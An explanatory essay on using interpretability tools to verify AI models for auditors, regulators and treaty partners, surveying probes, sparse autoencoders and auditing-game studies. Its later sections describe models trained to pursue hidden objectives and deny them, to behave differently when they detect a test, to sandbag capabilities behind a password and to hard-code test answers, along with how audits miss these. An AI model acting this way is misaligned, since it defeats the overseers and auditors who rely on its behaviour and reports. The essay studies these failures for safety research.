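# Interpretability as a means of checking AI systems: audits, regulation and international verification

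## What could looking inside a model tell an auditor, a regulator or a treaty partner?

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining the numbers inside it. Evaluators more commonly use behavioural evaluation, in which they give a model tasks or questions and judge only its outputs. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are hard to check in any other way because training produced the rules they follow, in a form that even their developers cannot simply read. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding faults such as a tendency to lie or to seek power. Amodei runs Anthropic, an AI company that does much of this research.

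A working scan would also matter to verifiers outside the company, meaning anyone who has to decide whether to believe what a developer or a state says about its models. These include auditors, regulators and perhaps one day the parties to a treaty.

### Weights and activations

A language model produces text through a long series of arithmetic operations. Software cuts the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through dozens of layers. At each layer, the model combines a token's list with information from earlier tokens, multiplies by fixed numbers and adds the result back to the list. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

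A model's weights are the numbers set by training. They stay the same for every user and every question, and anyone who has a copy of them has the model. As the model processes an input, it computes a new set of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has about 8 billion weights and produces 4,096 activations per token after each layer.

A model that refuses questions about weapons will decline to explain how to make a bomb but will explain how to make a cake. Its weights are the same in both cases, but its activations differ, and whatever produced the refusal is somewhere in that difference. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to look for it. A researcher can start from a concept, such as "dangerous request", and search the network for a trace of it, or take the network apart and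 try to work out what each piece does.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching

To build a probe for a concept such as harmfulness, a researcher collects a few hundred harmful and harmless questions, runs them through the model and records the activations x at one layer. A simple classifier then learns a coefficient for each activation (together, the list w) and an offset b, so that the score w · x + b is positive for the harmful questions and negative for the harmless ones. The trained classifier can then score any new question.

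Probes add little computation because they read activations that the model computes anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small second language model would need roughly 8 billion to read the same token. Companies already use probes in products. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), Anthropic runs them to catch instructions that attackers hide in emails and web pages. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's attempt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

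A probe's weakness is that it learns whatever happens to separate its two sets of training examples. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on harmful and harmless questions chosen so that alarming words appeared in both groups, such as how to kill a person and how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The probes still flagged 29% to 42% of a separate set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, so they were responding partly to how harmful a prompt sounded.

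Taking the network apart is harder, because its obvious parts make little sense on their own. Most single neurons respond to several unrelated things. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo it. It converts the activations x into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds x by adding up a fixed direction dⱼ for each active entry:

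x̂ = b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

In a common version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ|zⱼ|. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z is a feature. People, or another AI model, label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active.

Anthropic's researchers have traced such features for the bomb question in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder and published the work in March 2025 in their online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activate features for making a bomb, which feed features for dangerous weapon requests. Those feed a general group of "harmful request" and refusal features, which raise the probability of "I", the word that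 very often begins Claude's refusals. A later paper in the same series identifies a single "refuse and redirect" feature, which is active where a request is harmful and the reply offers an alternative. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to separate features common to many kinds of refusal from features specific to one kind. It finds candidate features by comparing how often each is active on harmful prompts that the model refused and on harmless prompts that it answered.

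The labels given to features are guesses, and some don't fit every case. *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), a primer for policymakers from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes a feature that researchers had labelled "word starts with the letter S". It was active on "stream", "send" and "store", but very often inactive on "short". The lists of features are also incomplete. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

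A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests for use. The researcher asks the bomb question, gets a refusal and stores all the activations, then asks the same question about a cake and gets an answer. The researcher then runs the cake question again, but overwrites the activations at one chosen layer and token with the stored ones from the bomb question and lets the rest of the calculation continue. If the model now refuses the cake question, the activations at that spot are enough to trigger a refusal. Swapping the other way, from cake to bomb, tests whether the refusal depends on that spot. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the method as a way to find components that are necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. Researchers usually measure how much the swap changes a chosen number, here the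 probability that the reply opens with "I". Repeating the swaps over many layers and tokens maps where signals "become causally effective", as *Weight Patching* (2026) puts it.

### Three verifiers with different reasons for distrust

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four assurance levels, which differ mainly in how much possible cheating the auditor accounts for.

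An auditor invited by the developer takes more on trust than a regulator or treaty partner does. The developer agrees the scope of the audit and grants access. At the lowest level of assurance, the auditor has a few weeks, queries the model through the company's interface and takes most of the company's statements at face value. Brundage and colleagues have in mind conclusions such as "three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks". At a higher level, an auditor with months of work, internal records and interviews can also catch sloppiness and selective reporting of favourable results. An auditor at either level still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

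A regulator can investigate without an invitation, demand documents and punish false statements, but it has to expect that a company facing a penalty will be less than fully truthful. Its legal powers also don't automatically give it access to the inside of the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical investigator who sees only inputs and outputs as an outside regulator called in after an incident, who needs the cooperation of the model's holder to go further. A determined regulator would want something more like the third level, with several years of continuous oversight, full access to every model and authority to examine any area of concern. Brundage and colleagues also bring in comprehensive interpretability research at this level.

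A state checking a rival is in the worst position. It has no court to appeal to, and its rival has intelligence services, chips and data centres of its own. The rival might train a model in secret, or present a harmless one for inspection while running another. Brundage and colleagues call their top level "treaty-grade" and say it could be used to verify safety standards between the United States and China. They concede that a very sceptical party would not rely on the third level when the stakes are very high. A probe reading that satisfies an invited auditor could therefore be worthless to a rival state, which would first ask whether someone had altered the model to produce it.

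### What a good test record leaves open

Verifiers also differ in what they need to know. Some need to check a capability claim, which is about what a model can or cannot do, such as "This model cannot design a working weapon." Others need to check a disposition claim, which is about what a model tends to do, such as "This model refuses to help with weapons, whoever asks and whether or not anyone is testing it."

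Either sort of claim can assert that something is present or absent, and that distinction matters more to a verifier than the sort of claim. One working weapon design proves that a model has the capability, and one helpful answer to a terrorist proves that its refusals can fail. But no number of failed attempts proves that a model lacks the capability or will always refuse, because the next prompt might succeed. Most of the assurances people want about dangerous models are claims of absence, such as that a model can't design a pathogen or has no hidden objective.

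For capabilities, testers can at least push hard, for instance by removing the refusals and retraining the model on the task. Dispositions bring a further difficulty, evaluation awareness: a model may pick up signs that it is under test and behave differently because of them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, worked out what follows. Suppose model A refuses every weapons question. Model B refuses them whenever the conversation looks like a test and answers some of them otherwise. Write π(a | h, z) for the probability that a model gives response a after conversation h, where z is whatever clue it has about being tested. A test suite covers a finite set of conversations. If A and B have the same π for all of those conversations and for every clue that can occur during testing, then each possible transcript is equally likely from either model, and so for any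 test record D

P_A(D) = P_B(D).

No way of scoring the record can then distinguish A from B better than chance, and running more tests of the same kind does not help.

The proof is short and depends almost entirely on the assumption that a model like B can exist. Santos-Grueiro therefore built one by fine-tuning the small open model Llama-3.2-3B to comply when a prompt carried explicit signs of evaluation and to diverge when the same intent came without them. This shows that such models are possible, but not how common they are. A failed test is still good evidence of a fault.

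Disguising tests better narrows the gap between a model's behaviour in testing and in real use. Santos-Grueiro derives a bound, V ≤ √(2I), where V is the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour between the two settings, and I is the information, in nats, that the model's clue carries about which setting it is in. If the clue carries no information, the behaviour cannot differ. But because of the square root, even a faint clue allows a large difference. A perfect clue carries about 0.69 nats, and one carrying only 0.02 would still allow a difference of up to 20 percentage points.

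If A and B run on the same software and respond differently to even one input, their weights must differ. The weights therefore contain a difference that the test record doesn't show, and B has to compute from the prompt whether there are signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro notes that whether anyone can find that computation and recognise what it does remains an open problem.

### Kinds of access

The checks a verifier can run depend on what the developer hands over. AI auditors now describe this access in terms that go back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The paper took black-, grey- and white-box access from software testing and added "outside-the-box" access, meaning everything about a model's development that is not in the model.

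| Access | What the verifier can do | What this could add about the model that refuses weapons questions |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Examples of refusals, or of refusals that fail |
| Grey-box | See some internals, such as output probabilities or some activations, or run the model with safeguards off | How close it came to answering; whether it could have answered |
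| White-box | Examine and modify all weights and activations | Which features drive the refusal; how little retraining removes it |
| Outside-the-box | Read documents, code, training data and internal test results; question staff | Whether the training data held weapons designs; what the developer's own tests found |

Casper and colleagues argue that each kind of access supports different conclusions, so an audit result means little unless the reader knows which kind the auditor had. Queries alone can show that failures exist but cannot guarantee that there are none, and they may increase public trust without good reason. Fine-tuning can reveal harmful abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Documents and training data let an auditor trace a fault to a decision someone made.

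They illustrate the value of interpretability with sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to its user. An auditor with black-box access who wants to show that a model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics can only collect conversations in which it did not. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had come across as conservative or liberal, because the model would then seem to lack the information it needs to pander. This evidence still depends on the classifier being good enough. Anthropic's researchers warned in the Transformer Circuits Thread that a search with their own methods that found no problem would justify only a "very modest update" towards thinking a model safe.

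Outside evaluators still often have only black-box access, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model from information about it, which they divide into training data, deployment set-up, internal evaluations and safeguards. The terms for access have also shifted in meaning. Charnock and colleagues count access to a version of the model without its refusal training as black-box, because the evaluator sees only outputs. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, "grey-box" means access to the logs and prompts of a business that uses someone else's model, but not to the model's internals. A verifier who reads that an audit was "grey-box" may therefore need to ask what the auditors could see.

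Supporters of interpretability as a checking tool argue that auditors, regulators and rival states could read a model's weights and activations to test claims that a record of good behaviour cannot settle, especially claims that something is absent from the model. They argue that this would make the research worth funding even if the main danger comes from competition between many developers and states rather than from a single deceptive model.

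## Why would it help when the danger comes from competition between many actors?

Suppose two AI companies each want to test a new model for three months before releasing it. Each suspects the other will stop after three weeks and take the customers, so both stop after three weeks. Neither company has built a deceptive model, and neither wanted this result. Researchers call such dangers structural, because they come from the actors' situation, or multipolar, because many actors share power.

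The case for interpretability in these situations depends on five claims:

1. Much of the danger from AI comes from races, falling standards and interactions among many systems.
2. Companies and states would accept restraint if they could see that their rivals were keeping to it.
3. Some of what they would need to see is a property of the rivals' models.
4. Interpretability can reveal such properties, and does so better than other methods.
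5. The research does not speed up the race by more than it calms it.

Every one of these has critics.

### Where the argument came from

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) made an early version of this argument in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how AI developers could back their promises with evidence. They wanted developers to make claims precise enough for outsiders to test, partly so that a developer could tell whether its competitors would follow best practice or cut corners to get ahead. They thought that a lack of verifiable claims could worsen a "race to the bottom" in which developers sacrifice safety, security, privacy or fairness. Their ten recommendations included interpretability research, outside audits and secure hardware. They also warned that misleading explanations of a model could create unwarranted trust.

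In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI risk, told several stories in which AI leads to human extinction, although no single person, company or AI system is the cause. In some of them, automated companies trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it, and competitive pressure keeps the process going. *How Interpretability Can Be Impactful* (2022) credits Critch with the point that if companies' systems and practices are opaque, nobody can easily tell which companies are keeping a safety agreement.

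Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher then at Anthropic, listed 19 reasons for doing interpretability research in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). The fifth, stated in a single sentence, was that actors who can interpret each other's systems will find it easier to trust each other. The eleventh was that regulators could write better rules if they or the companies had tools for auditing models. A small discussion group rated all 19 reasons, and trust between actors came last and regulation second to last. The group preferred reasons to do with understanding and checking one's own models. Nanda told readers not to take these quick ratings seriously.

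In episode 34 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, said that METR wanted to run whichever evaluations matter most to the argument that AI systems are safe. At the time those were tests of capability, but Barnes expected they might later be tests of alignment, meaning whether a model's aims are the ones its developers intended. If so, rivals will increasingly need to check claims about a model's dispositions, which good test results do the least to settle.

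### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have a simpler version of the argument, about computer programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who cannot see each other's plans both defect and get 1.

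Suppose each player now submits a program that can read the other program's code before choosing. One simple program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, they get 3 each. Neither can gain by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect, leaving the one who switched with at most 1.

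Requiring identical code is fragile, since a single differing character prevents cooperation. A more flexible program searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs will cooperate with each other, given enough time to search. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. The system can prove that if this statement is provable, both programs will find a proof and cooperate, so it can also prove that they cooperate.

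Critch lists this field, open-source game theory, among his research interests, along with reducing races between companies and nations. Only part of the theory applies to AI companies. A rival could copy a model's weights as easily as source code, but nobody can prove from them how a frontier model will behave, and interpretability can at best estimate how likely a behavior is. The theory also assumes that the program a player reads is the one that makes the choice. At an AI company, managers decide whether to rush a release, and reading the model would not reveal their plans.

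### An inspection game

With probabilities in place of proofs, a tool has to be good enough to make keeping an agreement pay. Take a party that could gain g by breaking one. A verifier examines its model with a tool that flags a violator with probability p and wrongly flags a compliant party with probability q. A flag costs the party L, perhaps through a fine, or because its rivals stop keeping the agreement too. The violator expects g − pL and the compliant party expects −qL, so compliance pays when

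(p − q)L > g.

Let g = 4 and L = 10.

| Tool | Compliant party expects | Violator expects | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6, q = 0.3 | −3 | −2 | Violating |
| p = 0.6, q = 0.1 | −1 | −2 | Complying |

The two tools catch violators equally often, but the first deters nobody because it flags so many innocent parties that complying does little to lower the chance of being accused. A penalty above about 13.3 would make the first tool deter violations, but compliant parties would then expect to lose about 4 to false alarms and might refuse to sign.

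Behavioural tests can do even worse. Nobody can tell the test records of Santos-Grueiro's two models apart, so p = q and no penalty is large enough. Any difference between p and q would have to come from inspecting the models' internals.

A cheat could also show the verifier a different model from the one it uses. If this works with probability s, the difference between p and q shrinks to (1 − s)(p − q). The better tool then deters cheating only if (1 − s) × 0.5 × 10 is more than 4, so s must be below 0.2. For example, it would not deter a cheat with a one-in-four chance of passing off a clean model.

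In a race, g also depends on what a state expects its rivals to do. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that states may assume others are secretly developing a forbidden technology, and develop it themselves for fear of falling behind. Suppose g is 4 for a state that expects its rivals to comply, and 6 for one that expects them to cheat. The better tool gives (p − q)L = 5, which is enough to deter the first state but not the second. The tool could therefore help sustain an agreement if states expected compliance from the start, but it would not stop rivals who already expected each other to cheat.

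The game also assumes that someone imposes the penalty L on violators. Brundage and colleagues point out that states rely mostly on reciprocity to punish violations. If one state breaks the agreement, the others can build the forbidden weapon too.

### Would rivals hold back if they could see?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that audits would change what rivals do. In a comment under Nanda's list, Shah argued that if an audit finds a model is fine, skipping the audit would have done no harm. If it finds the model is deadly, Shah argued, the developer holds it back and someone less careful destroys the world instead. Finding that a model is deadly might persuade everyone else to slow down, but Shah thought too many things had to go right for this, and was sceptical of global coordination, especially as advanced AI gets cheaper to build.

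A year later, in March 2023, Shah added that the comment had undersold audits. If people know that a company audits its models thoroughly, they worry less that it will release something risky, and so have less reason to race against it. Shah had no strong opinion on how much this matters. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought that an audit helps directly only if the developer understands its mistakes well enough to fix them, but acknowledged that it might also convince others that the developer isn't trying to cheat them. An audit can reassure rivals in either way only if they see it and believe it.

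Interpretability tools could also make a race worse by revealing how close it is, a worry raised in *How Interpretability Can Be Impactful*. A company that believed it was two years behind would have much more to gain from skipping tests if it discovered it was only two months behind. An inspection would reveal less if it returned only a yes or no to an agreed question.

### Well-behaved models and bad outcomes

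In the example of the two companies, perfectly honest and obedient models would have changed nothing. A scan of both models would have found no hidden objective, and both companies would still have stopped testing after three weeks. Critch calls what drives such cases a robust agent-agnostic process, one that depends little on which agents carry out which parts of it. Critch gives wars and economies as obvious examples. If one company replaces its model with a gentler one, a competitor can take that company's place and the process continues.

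Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argued that several AI systems can fail together even when none of their designers intended a conflict. *Re-Framing Interpretability, Transparency, and Explainability for MAS*, a 2026 workshop paper on multi-agent systems, argues that transparency has to cover the interactions between agents as well as the agents themselves. On this view, the property that needs checking often belongs to the group of agents rather than to any one model.

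One reply is that the danger is not really collective. A reader of Critch's post asked when an automated company that truly served its shareholders would use its resources against their interests. If it never would, then a disastrous production web must contain models that are failing their owners, and examining those models is the right way to find the fault. The argument is less convincing when the owners' own aims cause the danger, as when two states each want to be ahead.

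Supporters of interpretability can also accept the objection and claim only that interpretability is useful for agreements whose terms concern models. An agreement can change each party's incentives, and a verifier then needs only to check its terms, without having to detect the competition itself by examining models. *How Interpretability Can Be Impactful* describes a more ambitious idea from Critch and colleagues, in which AI systems arranged in a hierarchy would use interpretability tools to report on each other and to people, much as managers report to a chief executive. This would require far stronger tools than checking one agreed property of one model.

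### Checking conduct and chips instead

Many of the terms that would slow a race do not concern models at all.

| Term of an agreement | What a verifier would check | Use for interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | Chips, data centres, electricity | Little |
| Three months of testing before release | Test logs, records, staff | Little |
| No weapons research in the training data | Training records, what the model knows | Some |
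| No agent that would attack a rival's power grid | The agent's dispositions, which agents are running | Potentially a lot |

Hardware is by far the easiest of these to check. Brundage and colleagues call it "uniquely governable", at least in principle, because a chip can do only a known number of operations per second and inspectors can count and track chips. Code and models are harder to track because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Existing proposals for verifying AI treaties therefore give computing power a large role.

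Interpretability might still reveal misconduct that leaves traces in a model. *How Interpretability Can Be Impactful* suggests that if companies agree to restrict how they train, a finished model may have properties that show whether they complied. For example, if a model knows the details of a nerve agent's synthesis, its training data probably included them. This would work better for checking what a model was trained on than for checking how long its developer tested it.

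Even Amodei, who hopes for an "MRI for AI", puts more weight on other kinds of checking when dealing with competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". But his plan for the industry as a whole relies on evaluators who work inside companies with an employee's access, on governments and companies jointly governing the pace of development, and on coordination with China.

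### Treaties that AI agents obey

Interpretability would matter most to an agreement that depends on how AI agents behave when their own state orders them to break it. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes such agreements. States would deploy agents that follow instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. For example, if two states promised not to use AI against each other's power grids, an agent deployed by either state would refuse an order from one of its own generals to plan such an attack.

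A state could use treaty-following agents to bind itself in advance. Normally, a rival would have to monitor what all the state's agents do, which could expose military and commercial secrets. With treaty-following agents, the rival could concentrate on checking how the agents work. The proposal builds on existing practice. Companies already train models to follow written principles, and Scale AI, an American company, marketed a model called Defense Llama as trained on data that included international humanitarian law. The article says such agents would give states a "verifiable and self-executing commitment mechanism", provided that states can solve the remaining technical, legal and political problems.

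Building such an agent is easier than convincing a rival that one has built it. The rival has to believe that the agent will refuse its own government (a disposition claim) and that no password or unusual wording turns the refusal off (an absence claim). The government has every opportunity to add such an exception, and someone would have to look for it in the weights. The rival also needs to know that the agents in use have the same weights as the one it examined, and that nobody has retrained them since. Interpretability alone cannot establish this, and without that assurance, s in the inspection game could be close to 1.

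The agent must also decide what the treaty forbids, such as whether switching off a power station's billing system counts as an attack on the grid. The article considers having agents apply the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties, or giving a treaty its own rules and arbitrators. A rival examining an agent would therefore want to know how it understands the treaty as well as whether it is disposed to obey. The proposal covers agents that states deploy, not those that private companies or individuals run.

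### Could the research speed up the race?

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, 2023) rejects most of the arguments for interpretability on Nanda's list. Segerie argued that interpretability is "not the most direct way" to get coordination. Governance work and outreach to experts would do more, in Segerie's view, and a recent public statement on the risks of AI had already achieved more than interpretability probably ever would. But a company gives up almost nothing by signing a statement, so its rivals have little reason to check up on it. They do have a reason to check when the company has promised to give something up.

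Segerie also argued that the research could do harm, because people who understand how a model works can use that knowledge to make models faster and more capable. This is easier than making them safer, since capability is easier to measure. One of Segerie's examples was induction heads, small mechanisms that let a language model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. Their discovery had helped researchers design better architectures. Segerie concluded that really useful findings would be too dangerous to publish in a world with so little coordination. That would hinder verification in particular, since two rivals can hardly rely on a tool that one of them keeps secret.

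Some defenders of interpretability accept the factual part of this and are proud of it. *Assessing Skeptical Views of Interpretability Research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, credits induction heads with improvements to state space models, an alternative to the usual design of language models, and cites other gains in image recognition. It is much less clear how much such findings have sped up AI as a whole. A footnote to Segerie's essay mentions only two papers, both from the same laboratory, that had used interpretability to improve language models.

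The overall effect on safety depends on whether models become easier to understand as they become more capable. If developers got better models by designing them to be understandable, verifiers would benefit too. *How Interpretability Can Be Impactful* makes this point but also cites a warning from Critch and colleagues that interpretability could help researchers past a barrier to models that the same tools can no longer explain. In that case, the race would speed up without rivals becoming any easier to check.

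In a comment under the essay, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to Segerie's whole way of judging the field. Ngo argued that nobody can foresee the uses of a scientific breakthrough, any more than people could have listed the uses of electricity before they knew what it was. Ngo also thought that most research on coordination is shallow because it helps people act now but not work out how to do better later. Segerie replied that one still has to weigh the likely good against the likely harm. That is fair to ask of anyone who wants to fund interpretability for one particular use, such as checking rivals. In a later review of the essay, Segerie called some of its claims "now incorrect" and was more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, but stood by the essay's view of what the field should put first.

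## What have auditors found by looking inside models?

Sparse autoencoders made Segerie more hopeful, but a tool can produce plausible features and still be no help to someone looking for a flaw. Whether a tool helps is hard to test on a real frontier model, because nobody has a list of the model's flaws and auditors who find nothing can't tell whether they missed something. Researchers therefore train a model to have a known flaw and give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. They call the flawed model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study, and the exercise an auditing game.

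### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the game that most later ones build on, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They planted an objective concerning reward models, which learn from people's ratings to score a chatbot's answers, so that the chatbot can be trained to give answers that score well. The researchers wrote documents claiming that reward models have about 50 strange preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places and film recommendations. They trained a model on these documents, then trained it to act on most of the preferences and to hide that it was doing so. The model also acted on preferences that had appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

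Four teams then searched the model for anything worrying, and three of them found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and activations and search its training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

We can't tell from the game how much interpretability contributed. The winners used sparse autoencoders, but they also used unusual prompts and searched the training data, which contained documents that spelled out the preferences. Separating the effects of access to the weights and access to the data would have required one team with only the weights and another with only the data. This matters to a verifier because such documents wouldn't exist if a model had picked up a bad aim by accident, and a developer with something to hide wouldn't hand them over. Only one team lost, so bad luck or less skill could also explain the result.

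The researchers had also made the task easier by training the sparse autoencoder on text that included the planted documents. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the flawed model from Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model from Meta, and examined it with an off-the-shelf sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on those documents. One of the 20 features most active at the start of the model's replies was active when the model recommended a film, told the user to vote or added pointless decimals. The same feature was active on the documents describing these preferences, which suggests that a single mechanism underlies these otherwise dissimilar habits.

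However, the researchers already knew what to look for. In the original Llama model, the same feature is active mainly on chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor might easily have overlooked it. The researchers did not run a game with the rebuilt model and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

They also repeated two tricks that need only queries. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the other makes it complete a description of "the assistant" in the third person. In the original model, these revealed something about the preferences in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. Even at 1.2%, an auditor who draws 100 samples has about a 70% chance of seeing at least one such sample. In the rebuilt model, which had the same planted flaw, both rates fell to nearly zero, so an auditor limited to queries would have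 had almost no chance of finding it.

### An automated investigator and 56 models

People who have learned the answer can't play the game again, so games with human teams yield few results. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent instead of human teams and 56 models instead of one. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation, while others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

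The researchers made four versions of each behaviour. They planted it with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, either by showing it good denials or by using a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Each tool had 16 runs per target, or almost 900 runs altogether.

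| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writing the user's messages, with the same kind of helper | 53.2% |
| Replies whose opening words the investigator chooses, with the same kind of helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
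| Reports from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the last row shows a white-box tool. The researchers tested five such tools, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Whether the tools helped depended on how the researchers had made the target model.

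| How the behaviour got in | Training against confession | Average effect of adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

On the hardest targets, which were trained on conversations and with the stronger method, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of the four versions is most like a future frontier model with a real fault. But a verifier worried about concealment has more reason to care about the models that conceal well, and on those models the white-box tools made results worse on average.

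The most encouraging case for interpretability was a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator found this in 1 run out of 16. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, because it showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about particular laws. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the prompting tools to 15. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so these results probably overstate how well the tools work. On a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, it wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in most runs.

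Tools that gave good evidence when tested alone often failed to help the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call a "tool-to-agent gap". Sometimes the investigator didn't use them, as in two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion. Other tools produced false leads, which it pursued. For example, models pushed towards honesty confessed to faults they did not have. Petri's reports helped the investigator find a model that defers to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but its success with a model that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 runs to 37.

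In the clearest example, a model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which pointed almost directly to the behaviour, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. Even after reading a model's internals correctly, an investigator still has to form the right hypothesis from them and test it.

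A more capable investigator might close much of this gap. But planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of what a model represents, while a fault that developed over the whole of training could be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests interpretability tools in a similar way, also states that it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

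The prompting tools also had an artificial advantage. Raw text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on the document-trained models with milder training against confession, but these models had learned their behaviour from the same kind of text that the tool makes them continue. The tool also requires control over the raw text that reaches the model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give. An outside auditor would therefore need more than a public account to use the most successful tools in AuditBench, though much less than access to the weights.

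### Models that underperform on purpose

Models can hide capabilities as well as objectives. When a model does worse on a test than it could, this is called sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and FAR.AI, a research organisation, ran a game to see whether auditors could detect it (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team of three or four people trained five models, some of which scored well only if the prompt contained a password. The password let the red team prove that these models had the ability they were hiding. A blue team of similar size had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

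The red team could also give harmless models odd habits, such as switching between languages while reasoning, so the game could measure how often auditors wrongly flag a harmless model. Marks and colleagues could not measure this because they used only one model, and it did have a hidden problem.

In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes. In phase two, it had another 80 and could also retrain the models.

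| Model | What it was | Blue team's belief that it was sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two, slightly worse than chance. After phase one, it recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. Its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck. The team was 92% sure that Oak was sandbagging on a set of reasoning problems, where Oak was not sandbagging, and only 75% sure that it was sandbagging on the hacking exercises. The rules probably inflated these numbers, since the team could win only by giving at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every harmless model.

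Yew was a copy of a small trusted model, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team already had the original model for comparison. Because Yew looked larger than it effectively was, the team expected it to be more capable and took its ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones.

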